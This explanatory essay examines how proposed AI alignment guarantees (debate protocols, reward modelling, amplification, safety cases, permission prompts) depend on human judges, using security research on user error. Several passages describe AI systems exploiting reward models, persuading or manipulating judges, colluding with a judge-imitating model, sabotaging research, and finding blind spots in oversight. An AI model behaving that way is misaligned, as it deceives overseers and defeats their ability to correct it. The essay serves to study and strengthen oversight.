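# Human judges in alignment guarantees: what security's record of human failure implies

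## What it means for a guarantee to rest on a human judge

In AI safety, a guarantee is a proof or a structured argument that a system behaves acceptably if stated assumptions hold. Many proposed guarantees for advanced AI assume that a person will pick the right winner when two AI systems argue, notice that an answer is wrong, or refuse to let a dangerous action go ahead. That person is the judge. If a design combines several people's verdicts, the judge is the group. Security researchers have dealt with this dependence on people for much longer. A login page or a voting machine may protect people only if they read a warning or compare two numbers, and experimenters have recorded how often they do.

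In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that making a model behave as people want depends on human judgement at every stage. People curate the training data, state preferences between answers, audit the system and oversee it in use. Yet they argue that researchers have done strikingly little to examine the psychology of those judgements.

A guarantee is a conditional claim that an outcome follows if certain premises hold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, and this one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Buhl and colleagues argue that a certain kind of training would keep the agent's share of wrong answers low enough to prevent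 serious harm. One premise, which they call "good human input", is that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. If the premise is false, the argument is still valid, but it no longer gives grounds to trust the agent.

### A sound protocol and a deceived user

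Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have published many protocols (fixed sequences of messages between computers) with proofs that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. Many of these protocols still failed in use. *Ceremony Analysis*, by Radke, Boyd and colleagues, traces the failures to the models behind the proofs, which left out, among other things, attackers who trick users.

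Their main example comes from the security researcher Carl Ellison and concerns HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. An attacker sends a user a link that pairs the name of the user's bank with the address of the attacker's own machine. The software shows only the name, so the user clicks. The browser sets up an HTTPS connection to the attacker's machine, which holds a genuine certificate for its own address. That machine opens another HTTPS connection to the real bank and relays every page and reply between the user and the bank. When the user types a password, the attacker's machine decrypts it, keeps a copy and encrypts it again for the bank, which logs the attacker in to the account.

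HTTPS has worked as designed, and both connections are secure against eavesdroppers. But the user is connected to a thief instead of the bank, because the protocol leaves the choice of the right address to the user and the software did not display the address. Displaying it would help less than one might hope. Ellison asked how the user would have learned beforehand which address belongs to which name. When Radke and colleagues had people log their web security decisions for a week, no participant relied on the extra identity information that newer certificates offered. Most decided whether to deal with a bank or a shop by looking for the padlock symbol.

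The padlock could mislead users even without an attacker. Opera Mini, a browser for mobile phones, showed it even though Opera's own servers decrypted all the traffic on the way. A user who had correctly learned what the symbol meant in other browsers would draw the wrong conclusion. More generally, a judge can be careful and well informed and still have no chance of being right, given what is on the screen.

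In a 2005 cryptography conference talk on the encryption behind HTTPS, Ellison said, "Design a great protocol, prove it secure; add a user, it's insecure" (quoted in Hughes, 2005, *Another entry in the internet security hall of shame*). He proposed studying the whole security ceremony, which is a security protocol together with the people who take part in it. Protocol designers call whatever happens outside their messages "out-of-band", such as a phone call to confirm a number, a card that arrives by post, or a glance at the screen. A ceremony includes everything its participants must do, so the designer is responsible for these steps too.

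Designers, however, have no specification for the user. They know how a computer will respond to each message because they write the program it runs. Ellison (2007), in *Ceremony Design and Analysis*, therefore held that designers must learn the human part by observing people, though they can simply specify the rest. When a protocol involves a person and comes with a proof, Radke and colleagues recommend checking what the proof assumes about that person. They also concede that each new context of use is a new ceremony, which may not be secure even if the old one was, so analysts are always somewhat behind the users.

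### What the AI proposals ask of people

The AI proposals that call for this treatment fall into three groups. Theorists have worked out debate the furthest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides who won. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In one example, the systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the line of dispute that the debaters chose, not everything relevant to the two places. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues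 prove a theorem about an idealised version with a simple algorithm as the judge, but they treat whether debate works with people as a question for experiment.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a person hears one system's case and nobody contradicts it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned their consultant the true statement in some runs and the false one in others, and let the judge question it. Some researchers now use an AI model as the judge, and the judge's quality still matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened AI judge was much less accurate than a standard one when it heard one statement and one reply.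 A further rebuttal brought its accuracy almost back to the standard judge's level.

Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too large for them to check unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI complementarity*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the common idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge. In amplification, another of these methods, a person splits a question into smaller ones, the AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers into an overall one. Developers then train the system on the result so that it can take on larger questions next time. Amplification doesn't require an opponent to expose bad sub-answers, so the person has to ask questions that would reveal them. Irving and colleagues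 therefore see amplification and debate as relying on similar assumptions about people.

In the remaining group, a person approves an AI system's outputs or actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Such a prompt implies a guarantee that nothing harmful runs unless a person allows it. No theorem supports this guarantee, but many organisations rely on something like it. The judge also has a harder task than in debate, because nobody argues the other side. In August, an automated check took over the reviewing for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves,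 so the guarantee for those changes still rests on a human judge.

### Attentive, unmanipulated, competent

"The judge is good" is too vague a premise to test. It combines at least three claims: the judge is paying attention, nobody has manipulated the judge, and the judge can tell right from wrong on the matter at hand.

Human judges can fail by clicking through prompts without paying attention. Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands were probably harmless. A study commissioned by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. In the middle of a work session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. Even so, a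 tester who read the command could have recognised it as dangerous.

A person can read every word and still be misled if someone has arranged the words to mislead. The customer in Ellison's example looked at the link and drew the natural conclusion from it. The pressure in AI debates is subtler. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that slanting the presentation of one side's case, for instance with jargon or extra length, moved people's verdicts toward that side, whether or not it was right.

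A judge may also lack competence. UK AISI gives the example of a person who rates AI-written code but cannot tell, just from reading it, whether it will run. Nobody has deceived this judge, and concentrating harder would not help.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Fewer prompts may keep a reviewer alert, but they don't teach the reviewer to read code. A rival AI system that points out errors can make up for missing expertise, but it also gives the judge another source of persuasion to resist. The three parts leave out contested values, which Voudouris and colleagues also list as a bottleneck in human supervision. Where people disagree about what a good outcome is, there may be no correct verdict to measure a judge against, so the error rates that follow make sense only for questions that have a right answer.

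### Two ways to be wrong, and two patterns of error

A judge makes a false acceptance by passing something wrong or harmful, and a false rejection by refusing something right or harmless. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer lets 5 of the 20 through and refuses 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The false acceptance rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and the false rejection rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Overall, the reviewer is right 94.6% of the time. A second reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time but would stop none of the harmful commands. A useless judge can therefore have higher overall accuracy than a useful one, especially when harm is rare, as it normally is in a system in use.

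For safety, false acceptances usually matter more than false rejections. Irving and colleagues write of debates that people cannot follow: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But false rejections waste work, and in training they teach a system to avoid correct answers that look wrong. The two errors also may not be equally common. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judges were AI models, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the mistakes in 14 of 20 test conditions. Judges who heard only one side tended to accept a plausible story, while those who heard no argument tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected the right answer because they had arrived at a wrong rule.

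Either error can be random or systematic. A random error varies from one judgment to the next, so repetition can average it out. A systematic error is one that the same judge, or most judges, would repeat on the same question. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their mistakes are random and independent, their majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same question. This happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of the time. With five judges the figure falls to about 0.9%. But if all the judges share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority is also wrong on 10%, however many judges vote.

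Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also distinguishes the two by their remedies. Asking a question more often reduces noise, but avoiding a systematic error requires finding a different question. The 10% in the example is also optimistic, because it assumes that questions arrive independently of the judges' weak spot. A system rewarded according to their verdicts has an incentive to find and keep exploiting that spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that optimisation concentrates the mistakes in AI-written research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

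However, random error is harmless only when judgments are repeated. A training run may contain thousands of verdicts on similar questions, but a command that deletes a database needs only one approval, so a momentary lapse is enough to let it through.

### The order of work

To test a guarantee of this kind, an analyst first finds the assumption about the judge, which may be stated plainly, as in "the reviewer refuses every harmful command", or may sit inside a definition in a proof. The analyst then chooses a model of how real people depart from that assumption, such as a fixed chance of a slip, a chance that grows with fatigue, or a blind spot that an opponent can seek out. Security researchers have built formal models of users for this purpose. Next, the analyst estimates the failure rates from experiments on similar people doing similar tasks, and calculates how much of the guarantee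 remains. In the example above, a reviewer with a 25% false acceptance rate lets through 5 harmful commands in every 1,000. If that is too many for the setting, the design has to change, perhaps by adding a second check or limiting what any one approval can set in motion. Finally, the analyst tests the judge in use by mixing known bad cases with the real ones, because a new interface or a more persuasive AI system creates a new ceremony, and the old failure rates may not apply to it.

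## Finding what each proposal assumes about its judge

Few proposals state a testable assumption about the judge. In a theorem, the assumption is usually part of the definition of the function that represents a person. In a training method, it may be only a remark that checking is easier than doing. An analyst can find it by marking every point where a person's answer enters the argument, then asking who chose the question, how many answers the argument needs and which wrong answers it can tolerate. Debate is a good place to start because its theorists have written much of this down.

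### The original game and its made-to-order judge

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems, called Alice and Bob, can make only a limited number of statements. The judge might follow the instruction to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.

To find which problems such a game could solve, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve alone form the class P. If an AI system supplies a solution for the algorithm to check, the solvable problems form the class NP. Each further turn of argument and counterargument adds more problems, and a debate with polynomially many turns can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with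 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One problem in this class is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

A weak judge can settle a question it couldn't answer alone, such as how many primes there are in a range of a billion numbers. Alice states the total and how many lie in each half. If her total is wrong, so is her count for at least one half, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

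According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. The mathematician picks the judge to suit the problem. This judge never skips a step, and nothing the debaters write can alter its program, so it is attentive and unmanipulated by construction. The only competence it needs is one small check, which its designer built in. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody can design a human judge this way, so the theorem shows only that a good enough judge would suffice. Irving and colleagues accept this, and infer that debate works above some threshold of judging ability. They then ask whether people are above it.

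With human judges, debate depends entirely on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For that to hold, the judge must rule against a debater for one exposed flaw, even if that debater also made a more moving point that nobody answered. The judge must also give up a false belief when the argument goes against it, although people tend to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. In a debate about advanced mathematics, the judge may have to check that a conclusion about "free functors" follows from statements about "left adjoints" without knowing what either term means. To counter manipulation, Irving and colleagues rely on short statements and on the opponent, who can win by pointing out the attempt.

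They also wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested debates about written texts, dropped that rule, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. The rule is meant to reward honesty, but it requires judges to already have some of the competence that debate was supposed to supply.

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters trying to win changed which mistakes the judge made. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. The errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For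 example, a 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The induced distribution is the mix of questions that reaches the judge once AI systems have been trained to win. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to its error rate on this distribution.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate can also produce a wrong verdict even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice splits the range he picks into ten more, and so on. In the end the judge divides the large number by a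 single candidate, finds a remainder and correctly reports that the candidate is not a factor, so Alice wins.

This is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it emerged in debate experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the honest opponent can do no better than guess at random.

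The assumption that fails here is about the debaters, namely that the one who is right can find the decisive point. More attentive or more expert judges wouldn't help, because they never see the question that matters. An analyst who sees only the wrong verdict could easily blame the judge.

### Doubly-efficient debate: an oracle that cannot be wrong

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that don't require debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with no computational limits. The protocols are meant for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft that a model produces in training. One debater writes out its complete reasoning, the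 other names one step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

The proofs replace the person with a human oracle, a function that returns an answer to any question. They don't depend on how the oracle arrives at its answers. The simpler theorems assume the oracle is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same question. Debate can then settle any problem that a polynomial-time procedure could solve with unrestricted access to the oracle, and the honest side always wins. In the most general version, the judge must also be able to question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

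The theorem defines the correct answer as whatever the full procedure would return with this oracle's replies, so the oracle cannot make a mistake. That definition assumes all three parts of "the judge is good". If the real person misreads a clause, the theorem still holds, but it then guarantees a contract that this person would wrongly approve.

A further theorem lets the oracle's answers vary. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, and each answer is independent of the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its method and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree with her. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

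This version carries two conditions. Independence rules out raters who copy each other, and it also rules out putting the question again to a single rater who remembers the last answer. The other condition limits how sensitive the task may be to small changes in judgment. If the oracle's probabilities shift slightly, the probability of the final result may shift by at most K times as much. The number of human answers grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 calls for 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the one disputed question, because the protocol has to measure the raters' agreement to within about a sixth of a percentage point. That isn't a forecast of real costs, since the proof only needed a number that does not grow with the task, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses other constants. Still, "a constant number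 of human judgments" need not mean a number that anyone could pay for. (How much of the debate itself a judge has to consult is a separate matter, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) takes up.)

This theorem allows for random error but not systematic error. If most raters share a misconception about what counts as a flaw, the proof treats their rate of agreement as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that real judgment is fallible in many ways and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some subset of questions.

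They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument that a patient enough person could check from beginning to end. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single AI system and no opponent, but these also verify computations that consult an oracle.

### Prover-estimator debate: one verdict, at the highest stakes

Writing out the whole argument avoids obfuscation but gives up the main attraction of debate: the debaters can focus on one point and leave the rest unsaid. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that feature and change Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only states how probable each subclaim is and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether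 Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. If she correctly identifies the direction of his error, she gains in proportion to its size.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without finding the false one by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she has little to gain. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

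Until the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probabilities only with one another. Then the human judge answers a single small question. If Bob gave the final claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice called that too high, she gains 0.9 if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. The rewards grow each round so that an honest Alice can make up earlier losses once the truth comes out. The growth factor, ρ, also sets how stable an argument must be. If each subclaim has at most some small probability of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times that. For the claim that most studies support a drug, ρ is 4 when two thirds of them do. With that ρ and three rounds before the human one, the rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The judge's verdict therefore counts for about three times as much as the earlier rounds combined,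 so a mistake by the judge can outweigh everything the debaters got right.

The theorem has two halves, and they require different things. An honest Alice can secure a positive payoff against any Bob, provided that she can answer every subclaim and that her way of splitting the question is stable. Against a dishonest Alice, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold down her average payoff, and this half needs neither condition. When the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol therefore turns the claim down, which is a false rejection and not a false acceptance. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which broke the main theorem. Three of the authors found and repaired the error.)

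Both halves, however, require the judge to be a fixed oracle whose answers count as the truth. The margin of safety covers fragile arguments but not mistaken people. One attraction of the protocol is that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. But that payoff depends most heavily on human verdicts, so a shared human misconception would distort this measure too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list protection against systematic human error among the improvements still to be made.

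### Marking up a safety case

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case with prover-estimator debate in mind. It is a tree of numbered claims, together with "defeaters", conditions that would undermine the evidence for a claim. The argument rests on four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that the agent will not become much less accurate in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Each of the four depends on human judgment somewhere in the branch beneath it.

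Most of the marks fall under the claim that playing debate well means giving correct answers. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would pursue every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge to decide at the end of every branch. They then need to show that this procedure would reach the truth, which requires a limit on the systematic error of human verdicts. People have too little time to judge every debate, so a model imitates their verdicts, and there must also be a limit on how far it departs from them.

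The evidence for the limit on human error would come from trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known. Buhl and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it. Nobody knows what level of error is low enough, people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly where answers cannot be checked, and researchers can only look for the biases they know about. The limit on the imitation could fail in a different way, because the model that plays the judge might deliberately misrepresent human verdicts, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

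Another defeater is that the judge may see only the end of one branch of an argument. A debater could use a word in one sense in that branch and in another sense elsewhere, so that each small claim is true but the conclusion is false. The judge would have no way to notice, so the overall claim could fail even if every human verdict were correct.

The claim about training also depends on a human judge, though this is easier to overlook. Part of the evidence that training has settled down is that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable, which someone has to judge. The claim about use depends on the same judge as training. Every answer and action goes through debate again, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results, so a blind spot in the judge persists from training into use. A second copy of the system advises the developers on research, and people also monitor those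 conversations for attempts at manipulation.

Finally, to argue that the setting tolerates some errors, experts must estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a research project and whether they have thought of every route to serious harm. They make these judgments in advance and perhaps only once, so random errors cannot average out. The agent's finished research paper also has to pass several separate debates. This guards against a lapse in any one debate, but a flaw that the judge cannot see will pass them all. Buhl and colleagues sensibly treat each remaining error as the worst possible one, so they need not assume that what the judge misses is harmless.

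They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that they justify a system after it has been developed, while safety-critical industries use such cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. On that view, a list of the judge's likely failures belongs at the start of the design.

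### Ratings and subquestions

The competence assumption is unusually easy to find in training on human ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which people give feedback on an AI system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the system is trained to get high scores from the reward model. The paper numbers its two assumptions, which are that the reward model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It gives an exception to the latter, since judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it unless the system also has to explain its answer.

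Leike and colleagues say less about what happens when the system works against the judge. In one of their experiments, a system learned to play an Atari game using a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. They suggest keeping people involved throughout training to spot and correct such exploits, which also assumes that those people stay attentive. Even then, the system may exploit the people themselves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warn that a system trained to maximise user satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

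When a task is too hard for people to rate unaided, recursive reward modelling uses AI systems trained on simpler tasks to help them. For a system that writes fantasy novels, one assistant might summarise the plot and another check the grammar. The person must divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters. If nobody thinks to check for plagiarism, the system is free to plagiarise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also identifies choosing the simpler problems as the difficult part. Leike and colleagues hope that one assistant could propose a division and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants grow into larger ones in the systems they help train.

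Amplification requires the same thing of its judge more often, because a person chooses the subquestions and combines the answers at every step. In practice, a model learns to imitate these choices and takes over most of the work. The model needs continual updating because the answers that come back change as the system learns. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding distances in a network. It learned them almost as fast as a system trained directly on correct answers, and it used tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem instead of tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm split the problems, so this test also used an ideal judge in place of a human one. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

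### Specifications that people approve

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose replacing repeated human verdicts with a mathematical guarantee. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People don't have to understand the AI system or even the proof, as long as they can trust the program that checks proofs, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

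The assumption about human judges has moved to the world model and the specification, which are premises of the proof. In the versions that rely on human audit, experts examine the whole world model, or people inspect every part of a specification that an AI system has written. The difficulty of this work depends on the subject. A rule that a DNA synthesiser must never produce certain listed pathogens is short and definite, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm. A definition that fits ordinary cases may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable system optimises against it.

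Small gaps in the world model matter too. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. They also expect AI systems to suggest and criticise specifications, which would help the auditors but also give an AI system a chance to influence them.

An audit of this kind is one long judgment, made with time to think. A coding assistant's permission prompts are at the other extreme, because each requires a small decision but the user may face many of them a day.

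### The assumptions side by side

| Proposal | What the judge must do | How often | Parts assumed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Pick the more truthful debater from one line of argument | Once per debate; a model may imitate the judge in most | All three, with the opponent expected to expose manipulation and fill gaps in knowledge | Training rewards whatever persuades |
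| Doubly-efficient debate | Check one disputed step | A number that does not grow with the task, but may be large | All three, by definition of the oracle; one version allows independent random variation | A wrong step stands, along with everything built on it |
| Prover-estimator debate | Answer one small question in the last round | Once per debate | All three, by definition of the oracle | The largest reward goes to the wrong side |
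| Debate safety case | Judge debates in training and use; assess threats beforehand | Continually, mostly through a model that imitates people; threats perhaps once | Competent and unmanipulated; random lapses in debates should average out | The limit on the agent's error rate no longer holds |
| Training on ratings | Rate or compare outputs and notice exploits | On a sample, throughout training | All three | The reward model learns the mistake and the system exploits it |
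| Recursive reward modelling and amplification | Divide a task completely and combine the results | At every level, increasingly with AI help | Above all competence, at dividing as well as judging | Neglected aspects go unchecked, and errors may build up |
| Approved specification | Audit the specification and the world model | Once, and again after each change | Attentive and competent; also unmanipulated if AI helps with the drafting | The proof stays valid but certifies the wrong thing |
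| Permission prompts | Refuse every harmful action | At every prompt | All three, every time | The harmful action goes ahead |

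## Choosing a model of how the judge can fail

A proof that accounts for human error must state exactly which mistakes people can make and how many. Security researchers have written several sets of assumptions about this for protocols that involve people. The assumed user ranges from one who never errs to one who does whatever an attacker asks.

### From the perfect user to the one who will do anything

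In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (2016), Basin, Radomirović and Schmid define a human error as any departure from the steps that the protocol sets out for that person. The reason for the departure doesn't matter, so a careless customer, a confused one and one persuaded by a thief all make the same error if they take the same action. Most formal analyses treat people as infallible, meaning that they never depart from the steps.

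There are two ways to loosen the assumption that the person is infallible. One is to permit a fixed number of slips, such as skipping a check. Basin and colleagues call this a skilled human, who knows the protocol but sometimes errs. The other starts from an untrained human, who doesn't know the protocol and may take any step at any time, including telling an attacker everything. The analyst then adds rules that the person always obeys, and the result is called a rule-based human. Basin and colleagues concentrate on this approach because it suits ordinary customers. A bank can't expect them to know every step of its login procedure, but it can ask them not to reveal their passwords.

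They write down four rules. Under the first, a person never reveals a certain kind of information, such as a private key. Under the second, a person reveals it only to one named recipient over a channel nobody else can read, which suits passwords. Under the third, a person refuses every message of a certain kind, such as links to software updates. Under the fourth, a person compares every message of a certain kind with what they already know, and ignores the whole message if the two differ.

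Basin and colleagues check protocols with Tamarin, a program that looks for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated property or proves that none exists, however many times the protocol runs. The attacker in their model controls the network and can trick any number of other untrained people. This makes some goals impossible. For example, no protocol can keep secret what an untrained person knows, because the attacker can just ask them.

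### One bank transfer under three models

Their main example is MP-Auth, a protocol for using a bank's website from a computer that an attacker may control. The customer also has a phone, which holds the bank's public key and is outside the attacker's control. To log in, the customer types the password into the phone. The phone encrypts it for the bank, so the computer only passes on a message it cannot read. Tamarin proves that the bank can be sure who is logging in if the customer is infallible. An untrained customer may type the password into the computer instead, and the attacker can then log in without the customer. If the customer follows the rule that the password goes only into the phone, the bank can again be sure who is logging in.

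Transfers are harder to protect. The customer enters a transfer on the computer, which forwards it to the bank. The bank sends the details to the phone in encrypted form, the phone displays them, and the customer presses OK. An attacker can make the computer submit a different transfer. The phone displays the false details correctly, but an untrained customer presses OK without reading them. No combination of the four rules prevents this. Even the comparison rule applies only to messages that customers have read, and they can press OK without reading the details.

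Basin and colleagues therefore replace the button with a fresh code that the phone shows next to the transfer details. The transfer goes through only after the customer types in the code. An untrained customer can still copy the code and ignore the amount. But the comparison rule now works, since a customer who notices the wrong details discards the whole message, including the code.

Another protocol, Phoolproof, removes the need for a check. In the version that Basin and colleagues extended to cover transfers, the customer enters the transfer on the phone, which signs it. Because the computer cannot alter a signed message, the customer has nothing to compare. Of the six phone-based protocols they examined, only this one protects transfers even when the customer is untrained. An earlier comparison gave Phoolproof and Cronto the same rating in every security category, although Cronto's version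 for transfers depends on the comparison rule.

| What the customer does | Infallible customer | Rule-based customer | Untrained customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a password typed into the phone (MP-Auth) | Secure | Secure if the password goes only into the phone | Insecure |
| Confirms a transfer by pressing OK (MP-Auth) | Secure | Insecure under all four rules | Insecure |
| Confirms it by copying a code shown with the details (MP-Auth, revised) | Secure | Secure if the customer compares the details | Insecure |
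| Enters the transfer on the phone (Phoolproof, extended) | Secure | Secure without any rule | Secure |

A coding assistant's permission prompt works like the OK button, because the user can approve a command without reading it. Asking the user to copy a code would help only if the user also had something to compare the command with. The bank's customer has a note of the intended transfer, and Basin and colleagues assume that the note is accurate and that the customer reads it correctly. A developer who asked for a particular folder to be deleted can compare the command with that request. But the judge of a debate usually doesn't know the right answer, which is why the debate is needed. The comparison rule therefore suits approvals of specific instructions much better than it suits debates.

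Rule-based models also assume that a person never forgets or misapplies a rule. Basin and colleagues think a realistic model would combine rules with occasional slips, but the number of behaviours to check would grow dramatically. The results show only whether an attack is possible, not how likely it is, so an attack that needs a one-in-a-million blunder counts as much as one that would fool most customers.

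### Mistakes without an attacker

People often cause trouble even when nobody is attacking them. In *X-Men*, Sempreboni and Viganò argue that analysts should model users as something between an honest process that follows the specification and an attacker. Their tool, also called X-Men, takes a description of a security ceremony and produces altered versions, or mutations, in which the person skips an action, replaces one message with another or adds an action. Tamarin then checks each version.

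Their running example is the Oyster card, which London Underground passengers touch on a reader when they enter and leave. If a passenger touches in with an Oyster card and out with a bank card, the system records two incomplete journeys and may charge the maximum fare for both. At the time, that fare ranged from £8.00 to £19.80. Transport for London put up posters to warn passengers about such mistakes, which leaves passengers responsible for avoiding them.

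X-Men changes the machines' roles to match each human mistake, because a specification may not cover how a machine responds to that mistake. For example, it may not state what an exit gate does with a card that was never used to enter, although the programmers may have added a response later. If the analyst changed only the passenger's behaviour, the model of the gate would stop, and the analysis would miss whatever the real gate does next. Changing the machines' roles can cause false alarms, since an attack may depend on a response that the tool generated, so analysts have to try the attack on the real system.

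Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, added a mutation for doing things in the wrong order. They studied an AI-driven reception kiosk designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A visitor scans a booking code, clicks a link that arrives by email and receives a code that opens the turnstile. The analysis turned up three problems:

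- A visitor who scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link gets another link, because the kiosk accepts actions out of order.
- A visitor with a double booking can start two runs at once and be authenticated twice.
- A visitor who clicks a link from a different booking may get in if the booking system does not check which visit the link belongs to.

The study assumed no attacker was present and left out delays, such as a visitor using a link after it has expired. Quamara and Viganò plan to add delays.

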